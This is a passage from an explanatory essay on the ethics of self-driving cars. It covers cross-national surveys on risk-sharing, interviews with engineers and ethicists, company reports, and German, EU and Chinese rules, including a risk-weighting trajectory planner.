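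Applying the German answers directly to real streets would be a mistake, though. If a sideswipe killed 1 in 100 car occupants and 1 in 10 cyclists (invented figures), hitting a car with five people in it would cause 0.05 deaths on average, and hitting one cyclist would cause 0.1. The self-driving car should then move away from the cyclist and towards the full car, the reverse of what participants chose. Their answers were reasonable for a world where every crash kills everyone, but designers would have to account for realistic injury rates before using them.

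### The same preferences in eight countries

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to eight countries with different cultural backgrounds. Almost 11,000 people took part, an average of nearly 1,400 per country. In every country, the vast majority weighed the chance of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimising the chance. The national averages hardly differed. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries, as it had in Germany.

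People in all eight countries gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify, so the study did not confirm the cyclist's bonus seen in Germany. Since the German bonus was small, the larger study is the better guide. It suggests that people care about how badly someone could be hurt and give little weight to the choice of a bicycle itself. Cyclists would still get more room on a real street, because they are more likely to die if they are hit.

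Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on the ethics of everyday risk than on the ethics of crashing. Their results support this because people in different countries gave similar answers and didn't ask for one rule for themselves and another for everybody else.

However, some of the contrast with the Moral Machine comes from differences in the questions. The German lane task described the people in the cars only by their number, not by age, gender or status, and countries already mostly agreed on saving more lives. Countries might disagree about age again if a lane-position study showed a car full of children on one side and a car full of pensioners on the other.

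In the Moral Machine experiment, people in individualistic countries gave more weight to the number of lives saved than people elsewhere did. Krügel and Uhl found hardly any such difference between their eight countries. Everyday risk may be easier to agree on, or eight countries may be too few to show the pattern, since the Moral Machine comparison covered 130.

If the national samples measured the effect of passenger numbers about as precisely as the German study did, a country whose people cared half as much about those numbers as people elsewhere might not clearly stand out. The "hardly differs" finding is therefore good evidence against large national differences but weaker evidence against moderate ones.

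### Disagreement behind the averages

As on the Moral Machine, similar national averages can hide disagreement within each country.

An earlier project by Krügel and Uhl, with 1,011 participants in the United States, gives an idea of how much people differ. In the standard trolley problem, 92% wanted to divert the trolley from five people towards one. The researchers then gave the five a chance of getting out of the way in time. As that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, the share of participants who wanted to sacrifice the single person fell each time, reaching 49%.

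At that point the two options are equal in expected deaths, since five people who each have a 20% chance of dying make one expected death, the same as one person who is certain to die. If everyone were counting expected deaths, they would split evenly here, but nearly everyone would still divert the trolley when the five had a 50% chance of dying, because 2.5 expected deaths are worse than one. The share who diverted it fell gradually instead, so some people must have given the group's chance of escape more weight than a calculation of expected deaths does.

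In the last of the American experiments, a self-driving car without passengers came to a narrowing lane, where it could endanger either a group of five road workers or a single worker. The chance of an accident was always 1% for the single worker and ranged from 1% down to 0.2% for the group. Krügel reports almost the same pattern of answers as for the trolley, although the accidents were very unlikely.

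This complicates the idea that people agree more about everyday risk than about crashes. Small probabilities don't seem to change people's judgement much when they are outside observers, but in the German study they did change people's attitudes as passengers. An agreement based on passengers accepting a small risk would be worth having, since passengers are the customers, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh a small danger to a large group against a greater danger to one person.

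### Who passed the test, and what it cost them

Krügel and Uhl included people in the German study only if they answered two questions about the task correctly. Of the 4,104 who started, 1,807 (44%) did. Screening out people who misunderstood the task makes the answers more meaningful, but it also excludes more than half of the people whose values the study set out to measure. If people who find probabilities confusing would rather have a car that keeps to the middle, the results exaggerate support for anything more complicated.

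The choices were also hypothetical. Participants moved a drawing of a car and risked nothing themselves, and people like to think they would accept a little danger for others. Some evidence suggests that real drivers behave similarly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes software that can plan a car's movements from the point of view of any road user. Overall traffic risk fell the most when the software balanced everyone's risks, though the self-driving car then took on slightly more risk itself. The researchers consider this consistent with how humans drive. This makes the survey answers more believable, but it is far from showing that people would pay for such a car.

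The same work notes that a self-driving car may frighten people in a slower vehicle by pulling in front of them, even when the gap is objectively safe. The lane task left out this harm.

### The lone driver's objection

A rule that always favours the fuller car would repeatedly put people who drive alone at greater risk. Krügel and Uhl suggest that imposing a risk can be acceptable if a consensus supports it, and that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build that consensus. People who drive alone could object that they have not consented to a risk just because it reflects the average of other people's answers.

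The best answer to the lone driver is that most people are sometimes alone and sometimes in a full car. In the example with five people on one side and one on the other, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a risk of 1.0 per million if the self-driving car stays in the middle. If it moves right, their risk falls to 0.75, which gives them a selfish reason to agree to the rule. Someone who always drives alone has no such reason, because their risk rises to 1.5. This seems to me a reason for keeping the shift modest, as the German participants did on average, and perhaps for limiting how much extra risk a car may put on any one person.

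Moral theory doesn't supply an obvious limit. Krügel points out that a strict duty never to raise anyone else's risk would make ordinary social life almost impossible, since everyone who drives would violate it. Simply minimising expected deaths, by contrast, puts no limit on what one person may have to bear for the sake of a larger group.

A self-driving car would also have to detect how many people are in the cars around it, which it often can't do. A vehicle's size and type are much easier to detect, so a designer might use them instead. That could favour a large SUV with one person in it over a small car carrying a family.

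### Where countries do differ

Countries differ more visibly on whether people want to ride in a self-driving car at all. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in a 2021 poll of around 125,000 people in 121 countries, 65% said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*. The United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan followed at 44%, so a shared culture probably doesn't explain why these countries rank highest.

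A newer study, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, a group of research institutions that ask the same questions in each country. On average, 57% of people were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, choosing 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average, Americans were less comfortable, and concern was highest in the Philippines.

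Bautista and colleagues also found that only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses lies between countries. The rest is between people in the same country. Even a share this small can mean sizeable gaps between countries. By the usual formula for yes-or-no answers, if the share is 6% and 57% of people are uncomfortable in a typical country, about 46% would be uncomfortable in a country one standard deviation below it and 68% in a country one standard deviation above. A company choosing where to launch would notice that difference, but it would also find millions of people on both sides of the question in any country.

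Some of the differences between countries in this comparison may be differences between years, because the institutions collected the answers between late 2022 and early 2026. The 29 countries don't include China, where some of the largest robotaxi fleets operate, or any country in Latin America. For *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025) did survey people in Panama, along with the United States and Germany, asking 57 questions about their own driving and what they expect of self-driving cars. But they had only 157 participants, 41 of them in Panama. Even in a perfect random sample that small, a national percentage could be off by about 15 points by chance.

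Comfort with self-driving cars is a separate question from how they should share out risk. The same person can want a self-driving car to keep away from a full minibus and also want self-driving cars off the road. The surveys therefore give a company more reason to use one rule for sharing risk in different countries than to assume that people in one country will accept a launch because people in another welcomed it.

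## Engineers, companies, ethicists and the public: what each group puts first

Surveys about self-driving cars mostly cover the public, who do not program them. A much smaller group chooses the weights and safety distances, and until recently researchers had asked them very little. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with 24 experts in Switzerland, held between March 2022 and February 2023. Nine had programmed a self-driving car's decisions or developed another part of one. The rest included programmers of other automated systems, professors, company leaders and regulators.

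### Responsible but ill-equipped

Twelve of the 24 experts said they would bear some moral responsibility for how a car they worked on behaved, while five said they would bear none. Nine named the manufacturer as responsible. One thought it went too far to blame a 23-year-old programmer just out of school, who might be fired or silenced for pointing out a problem.

Few of the experts had thought much about the basis of their moral views. Eleven traced their views to their upbringing, often to their parents or religion, and only one described reaching a position through deliberate reflection. The interviewers then asked whether the experts' own morals would be a suitable guide for programming cars for unavoidable crashes. Two said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. One of the doubters admitted to being ambitious, aggressive and fond of risk. Another, who programs self-driving cars, would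 refuse to program a dilemma scenario without clear guidelines.

Seventeen experts wanted an ethical framework for programming cars, but they disagreed about who should enforce it. Six favoured government regulation, and six favoured a mixture of government rules and industry standards. One expert expected some companies to ignore anything short of a law. Another feared that companies would use a law to attack competitors, but also thought that self-regulators tend to be weak.

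The 17 experts' yes answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the interviewers asked about a framework directly and saying yes committed them to nothing. A framework would also take some of the blame off programmers, which one expert gave as a reason programmers would welcome it.

It's harder to get people in the industry to spend time on such guidance. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) describes a free online ethics guide for developers, with a part written for self-driving cars. The researchers emailed a survey about the guide to 40 companies in January 2024 and received nine responses. Respondents found the guide relatable but wanted more precise instructions and more examples. They also indicated that ethics comes up more often in the later phases of a project, when a design is presumably harder to change. Nine responses are too few to represent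 the industry, but the wish for precision matches what the Swiss experts said.

### Why experts change their minds

For *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025), the same Basel group later put dilemma scenarios to 46 experts, most of them from Western countries and 33 with direct experience of developing self-driving cars. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either crash into it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details, for instance by adding people or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the expert still agreed with their original answer.

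Thirteen experts kept both answers and eight changed both. Another eight changed one of the two, eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and six avoided the question. The reasons they gave are more informative than these totals:

| Reason for keeping or changing an answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| Fewer people should die | 17 |
| The car and pedestrians should obey the rules of the road | 10 |
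| Whoever took on the risk or caused the danger should bear it | 10 |
| Some people are of better character or more use to society | 5 |
| The car must protect its occupants | 3 |

Some of those who wanted to save the larger group argued on practical grounds that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so giving the group more room is safer. One expert who put rules first compared swerving into a bystander to removing a healthy person's organs to save ten patients, which doctors are not allowed to do.

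Eight experts refused to sacrifice the pedestrian in the boulder scenario no matter how many people were in the car, because the occupants had chosen to travel in it and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the risk for them. That stretches the idea of a chosen risk a long way, since the children had no more say in it than the pedestrian did.

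Experts also raised commercial considerations. One, choosing between saving a school bus full of children and saving one other person, first thought that saving the bus would be better for "company PR", then decided that killing the one person would also look bad. Another had heard from several companies that the people inside the car must survive, though this is hearsay.

Five experts wanted to weigh people's characters, while most members of the public prefer cars to ignore personal features if a survey lets them say so. But the interviewers had invited such answers from the experts by asking what they would like to know about the pedestrians. Milford and colleagues also point out that each expert faced different follow-up questions, so the counts can't show whether experts as a group care more about numbers than about rules.

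*That's just weird* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025), a further study of 46 experts, found that they hold humans ultimately responsible for what a car does in a collision. The experts thought cars lack gut feelings and intuition, but some still preferred to leave life-and-death decisions to the car.

### Thirteen reasons and a cyclist

Experts seem to agree more about ordinary driving. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 12 academics and six people from industry, who worked in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. They included ethicists, psychologists and a legal specialist as well as engineers.

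The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason. Five concern the car's place in society: obeying traffic law, behaving in ways others see as courteous, adapting to local customs, treating people fairly and protecting the environment. Three more are efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Two concern handling traffic: reducing risk and showing others what the car is about to do. The last three are technical: watching the road continuously, warning a human driver in good time before handing over control, and not relying on that driver to stay alert.

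One expert thought that Dutch and American cyclists may care equally about avoiding harm but behave differently at pedestrian crossings, so a car should adapt to local customs for giving way. Another warned against copying dangerous habits and wanted the car to follow the rules at a roundabout even where human drivers ignore them. The same expert would let a car depart from the speed limit to match the surrounding traffic when that was safer. In both cases, this expert valued the law mainly as a means to safety.

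The researchers then showed a video of a car catching up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The car may not cross the solid double yellow line into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

Only the legal specialist said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several other experts said it should overtake, arguing that following closely stresses the cyclist, frustrates passengers and other drivers, and disrupts traffic. One expert thought staying behind was safer, while another thought holding up traffic would create its own risks. Five expected a human to take the wheel and overtake, but a robotaxi has nobody to do that, so the company has to decide in advance whether its cars may break the rule to overtake.

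Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. The car should be pragmatic when strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with narrow exceptions.

The condition that safety be "fully maintained" can't strictly be met, because overtaking always adds some risk. A car driving at 40 km/h behind a cyclist at 20 km/h must gain about 28 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. That takes about 5 seconds, during which the car covers 56 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 56, so the overtaking car must be sure of about 110 metres of clear road. Double yellow lines are common where drivers can't see far enough ahead. Staying behind the cyclist for a kilometre would delay the passenger by 90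 seconds. Overtaking saves the passenger that time, while the cyclist and any oncoming driver share the added danger.

The interviewers also asked what the road users would do, not what they should do. The experts who said what they thought was right did so unprompted, so the study doesn't show what share of the 18 would let a car cross the line.

### What companies wrote, and what they left out

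Experts speaking anonymously can say things that their employers would not publish. For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) collected 86 business and technical reports published by 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California, including Waymo, Tesla, Cruise, Uber and Zoox. They checked the reports against 21 issues from AI ethics guidelines, first by reading them and then with a keyword search.

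More companies discussed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. The common good and sustainability came second, and human oversight third. No company discussed hidden costs, or fairness, non-discrimination and justice. The researchers counted inclusion and social cohesion as a separate issue, which ranked fifth, so the zero for fairness may partly reflect how they divided their list.

None of the reports described a dilemma scenario in philosophers' terms. Companies wrote instead about "edge cases", which they proposed to handle with better sensors, simulation and lower speeds near blind spots. Nuro came closest to describing a dilemma when it wrote that its delivery vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo. This was an easy promise to make because the vehicle carries no passengers.

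Several companies also aimed to build a car that would never be to blame for a crash. Intel wrote that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies favoured designs with the lowest risk of liability. Avoiding blame and avoiding injury often require the same driving, but a car can hit someone who steps out illegally and still be blameless. A company that cared only about liability would therefore have little reason to slow down for people who break the rules.

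These findings are dated, because the researchers drew their list of companies from June 2020, before California had given anyone a permit for deployment beyond testing. Companies also wrote the reports for investors, customers and regulators, so they could have discussed issues in meetings but left them out of the reports. Even so, the reports show which values companies thought it useful to advertise, and these did not include fairness.

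### AI practitioners and the American public

Despite that silence, the people who build AI may still care about fairness. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve. After removing inattentive participants, they compared 516 people from a representative sample of the public with 140 AI practitioners. They also surveyed 607 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), whose answers were close to the public's.

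Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated values such as privacy and safety as less important on average.

The survey was about AI in general, and none of its four scenarios, which involved a medical clinic, a bank, a marketing company and a film streaming service, included a car. People who work on loan software have good reason to worry about fairness, but engineers who build self-driving cars might put safety higher. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical even of people who work on AI.

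About 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups rated fairness. When asked to choose between fairness and performance, the public split almost evenly. Practitioners leaned further towards fairness, but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for politics, age and other characteristics.

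If car engineers resemble these practitioners, many of them value fairness even though their employers' reports leave it out. Hiring people with the right values would then not be enough, and someone would also have to make fairness a product requirement.

### Consent and fair exposure

Ethicists have neglected ordinary driving as well. Martinho and colleagues reviewed 238 scholarly articles on the ethics of self-driving cars, and more than half mentioned the trolley problem. But ethicists also make demands that the other groups seldom mention.

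One priority for ethicists is that responsibility must lead back to a person. Under the theory of meaningful human control, at least one human must understand what the system can really do and bear the moral consequences of its actions. When companies write about human control, they mostly discuss whether a remote operator can overrule the car. In 2018 AutoX let its operators override the car's decisions, while Mercedes-Benz and Intel left the final decision to the vehicle. Neither arrangement establishes who is responsible for the weights in the cost function.

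Another demand is for the consent of bystanders, who never agreed to share the road with robotaxis. The experts who chose to protect the pedestrian from the swerving car had consent in mind, although they were discussing crashes, not the small risks of everyday driving. Martinho and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist left out informed consent and the acceptance of risk, so their review could easily have missed any company that discussed them.

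Most human drivers also walk, so they bear a risk similar to the one they impose on others. A robotaxi company collects fares without bearing that physical risk. This difference weakens the objection that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. The objection is much stronger if the cars make walking safer, since few people would complain that nobody asked them before reducing their risk. But an average over all road users can't show that pedestrians in particular are safer.

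Fair exposure means that no group should bear too much of the danger. Suppose a city can choose between two designs, with these invented numbers of serious injuries over the same distance:

| Who is injured | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| People outside it | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 55 |

Design B causes the fewest injuries, but it leaves people outside the car worse off than human drivers do. Someone who cares about fair exposure could add a condition:

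$$\text{minimise } \sum_g h_g \quad \text{subject to } h_g \le h_g^{\text{human}} \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $h_g$ is the number of injuries to group $g$ with the new design, and $h_g^{\text{human}}$ is the number with human drivers. The condition rules out design B, which a pedestrian would object to, and leaves design A. A utilitarian would object to A because it injures five more people than B.

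*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reports that in many studies, engineers who train driving software by trial and error put safety limits into its scoring but largely leave out explicit ethical reasoning. A limit on total crashes, for example, would not stop a car from shifting danger onto pedestrians.

### Safety for whom, and at what price?

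Nearly everyone in these studies would say that safety comes first. That rules out some conduct, such as knowingly selling a dangerous car to meet a deadline. But it doesn't help anyone choose between designs A and B, because people who put safety first may mean the safety of passengers, of pedestrians, or of everyone combined.

"Safety first" is just as vague about how much to give up for safety. One Swiss expert said that companies must make their cars "100% reliable, not 99.9". If that refers to trips, 99.9% would mean about 500 failures a week for a company like Waymo, which provides half a million trips a week, so the expert has a point. But no company can reach 100%, and several admitted in their reports that their cars would sometimes crash. One of the 18 experts interviewed about everyday driving said that a car with zero risk might never move. Another Swiss expert wanted self-driving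 cars as fast as possible and worried that too many requirements would stop progress. Both Swiss experts could sincerely endorse "safety first" and still disagree by years about when to launch.

Sharing data is a more practical test of what companies would give up for safety. If one company's car nearly hits a child, the recording could help other companies avoid the same mistake, but also help competitors catch up. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) draws on interviews with insiders from twelve organisations to examine what keeps companies from sharing such data. A company that put everyone's safety ahead of its own advantage would share the recording unless it had a good reason not to, such as the privacy of the people in it.

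So the groups agree on safety, but their agreement doesn't extend to the decisions that designers have to make. The table summarizes what these studies and the earlier public surveys show about each group's values. "No evidence" means that they don't show how the group weighs a value, not that the group doesn't care about it. The gaps in the evidence are largest for mobility and cost, the values that a company is most likely to trade against safety.

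| Group | Safety | Legality | Fairness | Privacy | Mobility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and other experts | Comes first | The default, but several would break a rule to overtake | A few want equal treatment and equal access | A few are concerned | Efficient trips matter, after safety | A few worry that rides will be expensive |
| Companies (reports up to 2020) | The most common topic | Want clear rules on liability | Not discussed under that name | Some discuss it | No evidence | Mention their own liability, but no hidden costs |
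| Ethicists | Central, often through dilemma scenarios | Some see conflicts between liability and ethics | Some ask who bears the risk | Some discuss it | No evidence | No evidence |
| The public | In the top five for 76% of Americans (AI in general) | No evidence on whether cars may break rules | Most want equal treatment in dilemma scenarios | In the top five for over 60% of Americans (AI in general) | No evidence | No evidence |

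## Germany, China and Britain: three governments write the rules

A government, unlike a survey or an ethics guide, can require self-driving cars to follow certain values as a condition of using public roads. Germany, China and Britain have each tried to write down how a self-driving car must treat the people around it. In all three countries, a car needs official approval before it can drive itself on public roads, whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles.

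### Germany's ethics commission

Germany's transport ministry brought together 14 experts in September 2016, and the following June they published 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The other members included a philosopher, a business ethicist, a Catholic bishop, a former federal prosecutor, and the heads of the national motorists' club and the consumer federation. Carmakers had two seats, held by a member of Daimler's board and Volkswagen's head of research and development. No member represented an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

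Rule 7 puts human life above property and animals, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents an injury to a person. The members knew this could go wrong, because "damage to property" might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a city. They adopted the rule anyway, since engineers can program it and it will prevent harm in most cases.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These last two provisions appear to contradict each other.

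The ban on offsetting comes from German constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be using the innocent passengers only as a means of saving others. The commission applied the same principle to cars, so it regards killing one person to save several as wrong even in an emergency.

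The members argued that programming is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. They compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. For the same reason, someone who sometimes travels alone and sometimes in a full car can accept a rule that favours the fuller car.

But the commission added the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Hardly any real rule would meet this condition, because people who always drive alone would benefit less than others or even lose out.

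The commission's members could not agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger. For example, a car with failed brakes might be sliding towards six people but still able to steer enough to hit one of them instead of the other five. Most readers would want it to do so, and the commission thought that demanding the fewest deaths would be "reasonable" here, but it recommended further study.

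The members were trying to distinguish redirecting danger towards someone who was safe from choosing among people who were already in danger. The distinction is familiar in moral philosophy, but it is hard to apply in software that works with probabilities. A pedestrian on the pavement beside a skidding car might have a 5% chance of being hit before the car does anything, and the rules don't establish whether that makes the pedestrian "already threatened".

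The German commission's rules are also unclear about passengers. Under the rules, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved, but nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others. These principles conflict in the commission's own example, where a car on a hillside road can either drive over a cliff with its driver inside or head towards children playing in its path.

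Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, regretted that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) quote this complaint with some sympathy in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The complaint is fair about the question the commission left open, but it is weaker against the ban on personal features, because a constitutional right exists partly to protect people from what a majority prefers.

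### What the 2021 Act made binding

The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today, and parliament passed the Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes what the Act requires of a car's accident-avoidance system. Hölzer works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.

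The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The priority of life and the ban on considering age thus became law. The commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another is not among these three requirements, and Paulo and colleagues describe the regulation of such dilemmas as still ambiguous.

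German criminal law helps explain why lawmakers might avoid the subject of how many lives are at stake. The textbook case involves two shipwrecked sailors and a plank that can carry only one. If the second sailor pushes the first off and survives, the killing is illegal but goes unpunished, because people can't be expected to choose to drown. German lawyers who take the stricter view say this excuse covers only a person whose own life is in danger, so it would not cover an engineer who had programmed a car in advance to sacrifice one person for another.

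Paulo and colleagues think the stricter view is too harmful, because a car that may not choose between two groups might have to let both die so that the law can remain "blameless". They argue that a legal system can tolerate that outcome in shipwrecks because they are rare, but people drive every day.

International rules encourage designers to choose braking over swerving. UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the European Union, covers level 3 systems. It lets a car swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

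Hölzer concludes that all self-driving cars should brake by default. Swerving adds risks that the car can't estimate well, such as a rollover or a collision with someone it hasn't detected. Current systems also can't reliably recognise age, gender or status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Braking by default suits carmakers, since braking in lane is easy to defend in court, but it is also sound on most city streets, where a car that has room to change lanes usually has room to stop.

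If cars mostly brake, the ban on considering age barely restricts manufacturers. It also doesn't guarantee children equal treatment. Hölzer points out that small people are harder for sensors to detect, so a car could endanger children more than adults even without a rule about age. Developers have to label children in their training data and test the car on them separately to find and correct that fault. A sensible ban would therefore forbid using age to choose a victim but let developers use it in testing.

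Germany also decided who pays. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), explains that a vehicle's registered keeper remains liable even when not at fault. An injured cyclist can claim from the keeper's insurer without first proving whether the software, a sensor or the operator failed. It is much less clear how insurers and manufacturers should then divide the cost, and the research service considers this a major obstacle to wider use.

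### European principles as software

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of self-driving cars. The experts treated dilemma scenarios as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and called for "shared ethical principles" in how cars handle risk. They also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned these ideas into a working program, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

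The program generates many possible movements and estimates the risk each would pose to every road user nearby. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the speeds, masses, angle and point of impact, and on whether a vehicle's body protects the person, but not on age or gender. If a 2,000 kg SUV and a 1,000 kg car meet head-on at a combined 60 km/h, the small car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the SUV's by 20, so the people in the small car get the higher harm score.

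Next, the program excludes any movement that would exceed a maximum acceptable risk. This would settle the case of the cyclist and the double yellow line, which divided the experts in the previous section, because the car would stay behind the cyclist if overtaking exceeded the maximum. But the answer depends on where the maximum is set, and Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a value. If no acceptable movement is left, the program chooses based on risk alone, without regard to comfort or speed.

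Among the acceptable movements, the program chooses the one with the lowest total cost, which includes comfort and progress as well as risk. The risk part combines the other four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it penalises inequality. $J_M$ is based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. It can never reduce that weight to zero, so the car would still take a jaywalker's risk into account, but less than other people's. The $w$ terms are the weights.

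An example with invented risk scores shows that these principles can conflict. In it, the worst possible harm is the same for both movements and nobody is to blame.

| | Movement 1 | Movement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 3.9 |
| Risk to another driver | 1 | 3.9 |
| Risk to a cyclist | 4 | 3.9 |
| Average risk | 2 | 3.9 |
| Average difference | 2 | 0 |
| Cost with equal weights | 4 | 3.9 |

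With equal weights, the program selects movement 2, which nearly quadruples the risk to two people to lower the cyclist's by 0.1. Reducing the weight on equality by a tenth reverses the choice. Few real situations would be so extreme, but the weights matter as much as the list of principles.

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally as an example and left the actual weights to "a social consensus". They suggest that countries, or even individuals, might want different weights. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

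The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group and found that the ethical planner put pedestrians, cyclists and other road users at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to other road users was about the same with both planners, which the researchers attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They could not test the responsibility principle at all because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

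Critics have objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports this objection and adds that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. If the car is in another driver's blind spot, it would underestimate the danger to that driver because it has the better view. The paper also criticizes the planner for treating a crash as equally severe for both sides. This last criticism seems mistaken, since the harm formula gives the lighter vehicle the larger change in speed.

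In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that balanced everybody's perspectives accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself than a car that considered only its own, and it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic car did worst overall because it put itself in so much danger.

Both projects show that engineers can program fairness without deciding whose life is worth more. Neither German nor European rules yet set the weights, so a manufacturer using such a planner would still have to choose them.

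### China's ethics guidelines

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of driving automation on 23 July 2025. They came from a subcommittee on artificial intelligence within the national science ethics committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. They cover automation levels 0 to 5, so they apply to driver assistance as well as robotaxis.

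Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that the first priority is to protect human life, both inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable crash, the system should show great respect for life and "actively seek ways to minimize harm". Including people outside the car rules out a design that protects only its passengers, but it does not settle how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a pedestrian.

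"Minimise harm" is also imprecise, since it might mean the fewest deaths, the fewest injuries or the least harm to whoever suffers most. These meanings conflict when a car must either kill one person or break the legs of ten. The phrase fits easily with counting lives, which the German commission was very reluctant to allow.

Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, said innovation in this field "must fully consider the public's values and ethical concerns" (Wang, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*). That gives public opinion more prominence than the German commission did. But a developer who took the advice literally would have to decide which values to use, since people's answers about whom to save change when a survey lets them choose to treat everyone equally.

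Responsibility depends on the level of automation. At level 2 and below, the human driver is usually responsible, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Science and Technology has clearly defined corresponding ethical standards* (2025). Levels 3 and 4 form a separate stage of limited self-driving. A buyer therefore needs to know which level a car has. A manufacturer may be tempted to blur the difference, because a car that seems to drive itself is easier to sell.

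The guidelines prohibit developers from inventing or spreading claims that don't match what a system can really do, as GMT8 Press' *Publication of the "Guidelines for Research and Development Ethics of Autonomous Driving"* (2025) reports. That spring, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi electric car, the government had already barred manufacturers from promoting driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving", according to Hölzer.

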